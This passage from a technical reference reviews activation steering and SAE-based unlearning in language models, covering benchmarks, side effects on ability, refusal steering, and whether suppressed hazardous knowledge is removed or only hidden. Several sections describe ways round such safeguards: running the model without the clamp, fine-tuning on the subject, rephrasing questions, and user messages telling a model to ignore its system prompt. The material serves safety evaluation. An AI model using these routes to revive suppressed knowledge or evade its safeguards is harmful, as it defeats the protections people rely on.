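Suppose that 2 of 200 answers mention bridges without steering, 90 of 200 with steering, and 3 of 200 with a random direction. The rates are 1, 45 and 1.5 per cent, so the effect clearly comes from the chosen direction. A rate *p* measured on *n* prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rate of 45 per cent, this is 3.5 percentage points with 200 prompts but 11 points with 20, so 20 prompts are too few to compare two similar methods.

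The random directions are just as useful in the later steps. If they lower the mathematics score as much as the bridge direction does, the damage comes from the size of the edit, and a better direction won't help. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a stricter control than a random vector. The researchers shuffle the texts between the two groups before computing the difference of means. The resulting direction is unrelated to the concept but, unlike most random vectors, should still be one along which real activations vary.

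Their test suite, SteerScope (October 2026), also shows how broad steps 5 to 7 can be. It has eleven measures of side effects, which cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, and wrong decisions to comply or refuse. To combine them, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale, $s_j$, and take the average:

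$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{normal}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j},$$

with the sign reversed for measures where a lower value is better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 counts as a loss of 0.2, and a fall in exam accuracy from 60 to 55 per cent counts as 0.05. The average is convenient for ranking methods but can hide a disaster. A *D* of 0.09 could mean that every measure lost 9 per cent of its range, or that one lost all of it and the other ten were unaffected.

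### How AxBench grades an answer

Most comparisons of steering methods use the AxBench score, as the Eiffel Tower replication did. It is the harmonic mean of an answer's grades for the concept (*C*), relevance to the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*), each from 0 to 2:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}.$$

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little less than the ordinary mean of 1.67. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 get zero, whereas their ordinary mean would be 1.33. A perfect recipe that never mentions bridges therefore scores the same as the word "bridge" repeated a hundred times. This is sensible, since the engineer wanted neither, but it makes the three separate grades necessary for telling whether a low score came from steering too weakly or too strongly.

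For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten ordinary instructions. They use five to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the score, so they don't tune the strength on the answers that determine the score.

The concepts are a weaker point because they come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which Wu and colleagues admit tend towards particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very narrow, and that the instructions are a general sample not designed to test them. Jørgensen and Hansen also found grading errors, with several answers receiving a concept grade of 0 despite being close to the requested topic or even directly about it.

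### Twenty-nine features in Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the Golden Gate Bridge experiments, measured the effects of steering, where the earlier work had offered striking examples. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which is about biomedical research. They measured the intended effects with BBQ, a test of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They ran every test on every feature, even when the two seemed unrelated.

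At strengths between −5 and 5, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly close to normal. Outside that range it fell sharply, and at extreme values the model became unusable. All 29 features shared this range, which suggests that general damage depended more on the size of the edit than on the feature. The researchers could have missed small losses within the range, because they estimated each result from only ten samples per question.

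Even within the safe range, the effects were hard to predict from the features' labels. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent, the opposite of what its label might suggest. It also increased the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent.

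Some off-target effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in most categories, including age bias by 17 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In a small preliminary comparison, prompting had side effects similar to steering's on the abortion and immigration questions, so these effects may not be unique to steering.

### Refusal and philosophy in Phi-3 Mini

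O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) give a stronger warning about damage to general ability in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse more harmful requests. They identified the SAE features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped each candidate in turn, and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals. They compared it with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety first. All figures are percentages.

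| | No steering | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model much more likely to resist single harmful requests, but the model also refused many harmless ones, and its exam scores fell sharply at the higher setting. The system prompt protected the model better than steering did against attacks spread over several turns, and it hardly changed the exam scores.

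On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 Mini chose option C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals, which could have explained the lower exam scores, and found none. The clamp changed no weights, so the lower scores don't mean that the model had lost any knowledge.

The researchers also clamped a feature for philosophy, which is much closer to steering towards a topic. As intended, the model brought up Western philosophy where it was irrelevant, but its benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering in Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of harmful requests refused from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

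These losses may be larger than necessary. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini was small, with 24,576 features, and the researchers placed it at the sixth layer because it trained best there, though steering may work better at another layer. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky, which would prevent the losses on the exams.

### Results that don't transfer

Most steering studies test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that methods which worked well in the original papers often failed on other models. It did not test topic directions. Its most relevant methods turn examples of a task, such as naming the capitals of countries, into a vector meant to make the model do the task without seeing any examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected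 attention heads, and researchers add it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer.

They compared each result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached half of that accuracy and the share that reached nine tenths.

| Method | Half (%) | Nine tenths (%) |
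|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47 | 20 |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76 | 52 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 35 |

Searching for better settings helped a great deal, but the best layer and number of attention heads varied by model and task. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the best settings to aspects of model design such as the number of layers or vocabulary size. An engineer who moves to a new model will probably have to repeat the search.

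Changing the language of the prompt can also make steering worse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the researchers chose a strength for each method on English prompts, then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions. With difference-of-means vectors in Gemma 2 2B, the concept grade rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, so that grade alone would not have revealed the problem. The loss in relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. These vectors kept 46 per cent of their overall benefit in the other languages, while prompting kept all of it.

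### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

AxBench was the first large comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for including each concept and placed them before the user's request. For fine-tuning, they trained Gemma 2 models on answers that contained the concept. One version updated all the weights. Another, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations instead, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, reduces this edit to a single trained direction. The 2025 results, on the scale from 0 to 2, were as follows.

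| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The full fine-tuning results cover only the smaller model and 20 of the 500 concepts. Prompting improved most with the larger model, presumably because larger models follow instructions better. Differences of means and SAE features, the methods this reference mostly describes, performed far worse.

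Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE features for each concept by how well the features detected it in labelled texts. This didn't help (the average was 0.157), which fits the earlier finding that a feature can detect a topic without making the model write about it.

#### A defence of sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the problem was largely the features' labels. They made new labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature fired predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and features with a very low output score, kept the 50 best matches, and clamped those features in Gemma 2 9B.

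On several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below that for prompting. The concept grade alone nearly matched that of prompting, so most of the remaining gap must lie in relevance and fluency. Steering produced the right topic but damaged the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in finished products.

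The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the features, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on those concepts, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an advance on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept. The improvement is more likely to come from a better choice of features and from topics that are easier to express. The result is still encouraging for someone who wants to steer towards an ordinary topic, because "baseball" is a more typical target than most of AxBench's concepts.

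#### Vectors trained on preferences

Another response was to train the vector for the job. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, start from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without (*y*). They add the vector to the model's activations and compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y),$$

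where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so it favours vectors that make the answer with the concept likelier than the other one. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model considers the answer with the concept very unlikely.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the average log-probability per token is −2 with the concept and −1 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the averages to −1.2 and −2, $\Delta$ becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.37. A second term does the reverse with the direction removed from the activations, which also trains the same vector to suppress the concept.

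The resulting vectors beat prompting in only one of six settings, an early layer of the smallest model. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, vectors trained simply to make the concept answers likely scored 0.788, while AxBench had reported 0.024 for a nearly identical method. The preference-trained vectors scored 0.892, so the preferences weren't the main source of the improvement over AxBench. The new version of the simpler method varied the strength at random during training and used a more thorough search for settings. Some of AxBench's low scores evidently resulted from poor training recipes.

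#### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a successful prompt does to the activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, quite unlike adding a constant vector everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the current activation,

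$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v,$$

so that the steered activations would match the prompted ones. Applied at every layer, this beat prompting on AxBench.

| Model | Prompting | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, preference training | Prompt imitation, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.120 |
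| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | – |

The layer numbers for Gemma 2 identify the set of concepts. The Gemma 3 scores come from fewer concepts and much longer answers, so only comparisons within a row are safe. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the testing conditions matter. It reports a score of 0.914 for a LoRA on AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench itself. In the 2026 test, the answers were half as long, the instructions were different, and the learning rate was chosen by the steering score.

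The gain from imitating a prompt came from stronger expression of the concept, and in the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. AxBench's score includes that loss of relevance but not damage outside the answers it grades. In October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested prompt imitation and 22 other methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on its eleven measures. Imitating a prompt raised the concept grade by 1.30 in Gemma 2 9B, with an average loss *D* of 0.12. In the two models tested, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Trained edits generally offered a better compromise between expressing the concept and limiting damage than differences of means and SAE features did, and stronger steering generally did more damage.

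This ranking gives all eleven measures equal weight, so someone who cares only about fluent answers might rank the methods differently. But for an engineer who only wants a model to mention bridges and can write a system prompt, prompting is still the best option.

### What steering offers that a prompt does not

The most practical advantage of steering over prompting is that engineers can adjust its strength continuously. They can raise the steering strength by 5 per cent, whereas changing a prompt from "mention bridges often" to "mention bridges very often" has no predictable effect. Steering can also have a stronger effect than a prompt, if the engineer accepts the damage to the model's output.

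Steering also combines well with written instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format and language, such as answering in a given number of sections. Steering alone didn't consistently beat the written instruction, but steering a single layer as well as giving the instruction helped in all four models. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of instructions followed rose from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 61.8 to 85.5 per cent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

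Users can override a system prompt more easily than a steering vector. Wu and colleagues tested preference-trained vectors by having models avoid 20 kinds of output while the user's message told them to ignore the system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, a system prompt placed before the message scored 0.427 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.275 in the 27-billion one, while the vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. On ordinary requests to avoid a concept, without this attack, the prompt did better than the vectors.

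A vector also takes up no room in the context. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) generated prompts using AxBench's method that averaged 93 tokens. The model has to process these tokens and keep them available for attention, whereas a vector requires one addition per generated token at each steered layer. The saving is small for a single conversation, and a service that stores the processed prompt can avoid some of the extra computation.

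Steering requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models usually lack. Researchers with that access can also use steering to check feature labels.

### Raising scores on ordinary tasks

So far, general ability has appeared only as something that steering damages. *CorrSteer* (2025) tried to improve it, using SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method works as follows:

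1. Have the model answer a few thousand training questions, and record each feature's highest value while the model writes its answer.
2. Compute the correlation between that value and whether the answer was right.
3. At each layer, choose the feature with the highest positive correlation.
4. Add its decoder direction while the model answers new questions, with the feature's average value on correct answers as the strength.

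In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised MMLU accuracy from 52.21 to 55.48 per cent. Fine-tuning reached 55.75 per cent but changed 2,724 answers, compared with 879 for steering. *CorrSteer* measures the harm with the side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that become wrong. The ratio was 0.21 for steering and 0.41 for fine-tuning, or about 185 newly wrong answers against about 1,120. An engineer who wants to leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged might well prefer steering, since its accuracy is nearly the same.

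To test whether Gemma had gained access to more knowledge or just become better at multiple-choice tests, the researchers removed the features that seemed to concern structure and formatting. The remaining features still raised accuracy to 55.12 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the improvement comes from knowledge. Their other results make this doubtful. The features chosen on MMLU also raised scores on the BBQ bias test by 4.91 points, though BBQ shares little with MMLU except the multiple-choice format. Features chosen on BBQ improved MMLU scores as well. Random features reduced MMLU accuracy to 6.29 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the steered model must often have failed to name a valid option. MMLU accuracy depends so much on how the model answers that it is a poor measure of small changes in what the model can recall.

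In either case the knowledge was already in the weights. The same applies to behaviour in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Steering raised the share of harmful requests that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused from 0.71 per cent to 17.86 per cent. When asked for instructions on stealing enriched uranium, the steered model replied that it didn't know and was not a nuclear physicist.

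Function vectors can also be read as task gains of this sort. They can bring the accuracy of a model given no examples close to its accuracy with five, although Da Silva and colleagues found that this often fails. In mathematics, Xie's fading edits and GPT-6 Astra's direction against loops seem to have helped by changing how a model works through a problem.

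## Suppressing a topic, and whether the knowledge is gone

Suppressing a topic is harder than amplifying it. An engineer can always raise the value of a feature that represents bridges, but ablating the feature, which means setting its value to zero, does nothing when the value is already zero. The model may still be about to write "bridge", because this feature may respond to bridges in the text while other features make the model write about them.

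Those other features are a problem even when the first one is active. The Eiffel Tower replication found 19 features for the tower. Amplifying one was enough to make the model bring up the tower, but suppressing one leaves the other 18 in place. Suppose three features each add 3 to the score of the right answer, giving it a lead of 9 over its only rival and a probability of 99.99 per cent. Ablating one feature cuts the lead to 6 and the probability to 99.8 per cent. Ablating two cuts the probability to 95 per cent, and ablating all three cuts it to 50. An engineer could therefore ablate a feature that contributes to the answer and see almost no change.

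A negative clamp avoids both problems, because it subtracts the feature's decoder vector even where the feature is off, and a strong enough push outweighs the features that remain. But subtracting a vector means adding its opposite, which can have unintended effects. Suppressing Gemma's disclaimer feature made the model speak as "we", and suppressing three Qwen features together filled a recipe with codes. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* describes a method that moves the activations for unwanted material to a chosen region, where the model responds that it cannot answer.

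### Making a model fail an exam

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions on one subject. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, and guessing gets a quarter of them right, so they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. The older Gemma model did this for 172 of the 1,273 questions.

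One SAE feature in that model fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the right option mentions selective pressure. With the feature set to zero, the model still chose option A with a probability above 99 per cent. At clamp values between −10 and −15 it began to favour option C, and at about −20 it chose C with a probability above 99 per cent. The feature's highest value on the benchmark was 10.88, so the clamp at −20 was nearly twice as large in the opposite direction.

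At least with the options in that order, the model was as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one. If it had simply lost the fact, it would presumably have spread its guesses across the options. Over all 24 orders it got 5 right, about as many as it would get by always choosing the same letter.

On the newer Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 20 features made the model fail a large share of the biology questions. Farrell and colleagues compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that changes the weights to disrupt activations on the unwanted material. The two methods lowered the biology score by similar amounts. Clamping hurt performance more than RMU did on unrelated exam questions, but less on predicting ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that SAEs, or the way they are used, would have to improve a lot.

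### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Part of the trouble was that the clamp acted wherever a selected feature fired, whatever the text was about. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first decide whether the whole prompt concerns the subject. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), works as follows:

1. Compare each feature's average squared activation on texts about the subject with its average on ordinary texts, and select about 20 features that strongly favour the subject.
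2. For a new prompt, compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires.
3. If the share exceeds a threshold, set all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

If the selected features fire on 14 of a prompt's 40 tokens, the share is 35 per cent. The researchers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary Wikipedia texts fell below it. About one such text in twenty would still trigger the clamp.

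The test used only questions that Gemma 2 2B had already answered correctly in every order, so the unedited model necessarily scores 100 per cent.

| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.22 | 99.03 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 |

DSG brought the biology score close to chance, and the model answered about two fewer of the 305 questions on other subjects correctly. Those questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they don't test whether the model could still answer ordinary biology questions. For a second test, on cybersecurity, the researchers replaced computer science with biology, which removed the subject closest to cybersecurity from the comparison. The table reports the settings with the lowest score on hazardous questions among those that kept at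 least 99 per cent on the other subjects, which makes every method look better than it is.

A test on the Harry Potter novels gives more convincing evidence about the effect on related knowledge. The researchers first trained the model on the novels, then tried to make it forget them while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopaedia about the same stories. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 33.90 to 1.79, while its score on the encyclopaedia rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. Its ability to reproduce passages of the novels word for word fell by only about 45 per cent.

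In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) also found that a conditional clamp kept more of the model's harmless knowledge than the 2024 method did.

### Training the suppression into the weights

All these clamps work only while someone runs the SAE alongside the model. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, instead use an SAE to guide fine-tuning. They select the features that fire more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then train a LoRA to minimise

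$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The first term penalises activation of the selected features on hazardous texts. The second penalises any change in the model's activations on harmless texts, and the third does the same for a small set of sentences about the field, to keep the writing fluent. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

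Each cell below gives the score before and after. Fluency runs from 0 to 2 and comes from texts written about the field.

| Model and subject | Hazardous questions (%) | Harmless questions, same field (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 68.29 → 30.93 | 76.81 → 74.13 | 61.15 → 60.28 | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biology | 55.26 → 29.67 | 55.27 → 54.45 | 46.30 → 46.33 | 1.07 → 0.92 |
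| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 40.95 → 29.38 | 54.00 → 53.00 | 61.15 → 58.86 | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 33.90 → 27.26 | 39.00 → 38.00 | 46.30 → 46.26 | 1.05 → 0.81 |

This is a better test than DSG's because it includes harmless questions from the same field, and because Ashuach and colleagues chose their settings on one half of the questions and reported results on the other half. In Llama, RMU left the hazardous biology score a little higher (34.54 per cent) and cut the harmless biology score to 67.75 per cent. The cybersecurity results are less informative because the models started not far above chance.

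The fluency column shows damage that the exams don't measure. Llama lost more than a third of its fluency on biology prompts, including harmless ones, although RMU did even worse, at 0.56. Some of the features also had mixed meanings. One that Neuronpedia labels as about flowers also fires on text about viral replication, so training against it could affect both.

Low feature activations are also weak evidence that a model has forgotten a topic. Training lowers the activations of features in one fixed SAE, and the model could meet that objective by representing the same content in directions that the SAE assigns to other features or misses altogether. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) targets the weights more directly, by finding the parameters that encode a concept and editing them.

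### Hidden or removed

Clamping a feature leaves the knowledge in the weights, so only methods that change the weights could remove it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied whether such methods do, using public models that had been trained in various ways to forget the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model to find out how each family of methods lowered the score and whether the facts remained. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

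The main figures are in a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the ordinary test, in which a model picks a letter, some models scored close to 25 per cent, as though they were guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training.

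A model can fail the first test and pass the second. Asked when a bridge opened, for example, it may choose option C, which is wrong, yet give the correct year, "1937", a higher probability than any of the other three years. It has retained the year but lost the ability to pick the matching letter. The result is less clear for the other nine models, because a model can fail both tests and still hold the facts in some form that neither test detects.

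The comparison of neurons suggests two ways of hiding knowledge. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a trigger that disrupts the computation. 新智元 notes that the methods which looked most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group. In other models, the middle layers seem to compute the answer, and later layers then suppress it.

The trigger is uncomfortably similar to an SAE clamp, in which the encoder detects the subject and the decoder vector pushes the activation away from its normal course. Farrell and colleagues had worried about this and tested it by keeping the detector but pushing along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, random directions lowered the biology score much less and damaged the text more, so the chosen directions mattered. In the older Gemma, random directions worked just as well. There the SAE may have served mainly to detect the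 subject, and any large disruption at that point would have lowered the score.

Retraining provides further evidence. Deeb and Roger proposed a test using facts that can't be inferred from one another, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains the logic. Suppose a model was meant to forget the opening years of 100 bridges. A tester retrains it on 80 of them and asks about the other 20. The 80 years contain no information about the 20, so if the model now gets the 20 right, it must have retained them, and the retraining only got it to answer again. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to as much as 88 per cent of its original level.

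### How a model stores one fact

Removing a fact is harder because a model usually doesn't keep it in one place. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons until a model got a fact wrong. For 15 of 18 test facts, this took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several paths to the answer.

When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges fits the information that remained, since he is also a famous Latin American writer. Losing part of a fact can therefore produce a plausible error, which would count as successful forgetting on an exam, although a user would probably prefer "I don't know".

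Readable pieces make a fact easier to find, but they also mean that facts share parts. A neuron that stands for Latin American literature presumably helps with many books. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) makes the same point with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by making the model forget that Paris is France's capital, what "capital" means, or that an answer should follow "is". All three lower the score on the target question, but the last two would also damage much else that the model can do.

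SAE features overlap in a similar way. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about invented authors. They then turned down the features most specific to one author. Their measure of success divides the rise in prediction loss on that author by the rise on the others:

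$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}}}{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}.$$

A value of 1 means equal damage to both. In GPT-2 Large, *S* rose from 1.08 with an SAE of about 4,000 features to 5.52 with one of about 64,000. It also rose in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, from 3.08 to 6.06, but fell slightly in the smallest GPT-2, from 2.34 to 2.03. The overlap followed a similar pattern. Of the small SAE's most author-specific features in GPT-2 Large, 90 per cent of those active on either set of texts were active on both, compared with 47 per cent for the large SAE.

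Larger SAEs therefore seem to separate neighbouring facts better in larger models, although even in the best result, loss on the other authors rises by one unit for every six on the target. Part of the improvement may come from better reconstruction, since small SAEs usually reconstruct worse. As Hatua and colleagues describe the edit, the model continues from the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, so a poor reconstruction would raise the loss on all authors alike and pull *S* towards 1.

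### When hiding is enough

Many uses don't require deletion. A company that runs a model on its own servers may only need it to stop answering questions on some subject. Its customers see only text, so they cannot switch off a clamp. The company might restore access for a hospital or a security firm with good reason to ask, which would be impossible if the knowledge were gone. A conditional clamp also leaves the model's answers to most requests unchanged. When Muhamed and colleagues suppressed four sets of news articles one after another, DSG kept working well, while fine-tuning methods damaged the model more with each set. They also got good results on WMDP without any example texts, by searching Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking 20 features from each search, though they picked the best of several thresholds.

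Anyone who has the weights can bypass this defence by running the model without the SAE. Customers who can only fine-tune the model can still weaken the defence. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, further training on the subject slowly raised the score of a model with DSG. Keeping DSG active during the training as well reduced general ability somewhat. It held the score near chance for about seven passes through the data, after which the score recovered.

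Keeping a model from learning the material appears to hold up better than trying to remove it afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering the training data was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. However, developers have to decide what to filter before training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explores a compromise that keeps the sensitive knowledge in removable modules.

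### Before calling a topic removed

A tester should begin with questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, which the 24 answer orders help identify. It also helps to check which letters the model picks after the edit. Farrell and colleagues' RMU model picked option A on 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent before the edit, which suggests that the edit damaged the model's way of answering more than it removed knowledge.

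The next step is to test the model in other ways, by letting it answer in its own words, rephrasing the question, and ranking answers by probability. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a Microsoft Research article, reports that models which had passed standard tests of forgetting produced different results when researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

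Closely related topics need tests too, such as general biology when the suppressed topic is virology. Some of these tests should use written answers, because Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. In the same experiments, which tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models, one type of steering direction worked no better than random directions. The tester should therefore also compare the topic-suppressing edit with random edits of the same size.

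A model that passes all these tests may have changed only its behaviour, by no longer expressing the knowledge. To claim that the knowledge itself has changed, the tester also has to remove any run-time edit, retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. The tester should give the same retraining to a comparable model that never learned the facts, because practice with the format alone can raise a score. If the edited model's score rises more, the extra gain comes from knowledge that the edit left behind.

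## When in training a model becomes steerable

A model's weights start out as random numbers, so at the beginning of training there is no bridge feature to amplify. Anyone who wants to edit features at intermediate checkpoints needs to know when usable directions appear. Two studies have looked for this point, which came about 0.2 per cent of the way through pretraining in one and about two thirds of the way through in the other.

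### Character traits in OLMo-3 and Apertus

The early date comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). They followed four character traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. They repeated the work on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. A persona vector is the difference-of-means vector for a trait.

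A model fresh from pretraining doesn't reliably obey an instruction to be evil, so the researchers had it continue sentences about a character called Alex:

1. Describe Alex as cruel or as kind, and add an unfinished sentence, for instance about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.
2. Let the checkpoint continue the text, and keep only continuations that a judge model scores above 50 out of 100 for both the intended character and coherence.
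3. Average the activations over the generated tokens in each group, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add the resulting vector while the checkpoint continues new sentences about Alex, this time without any description of him.

Activation lengths varied widely between checkpoints, so the study set the steering strength as a fixed fraction of activation length instead of a fixed number of units. For OLMo-3, this fraction was 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour.

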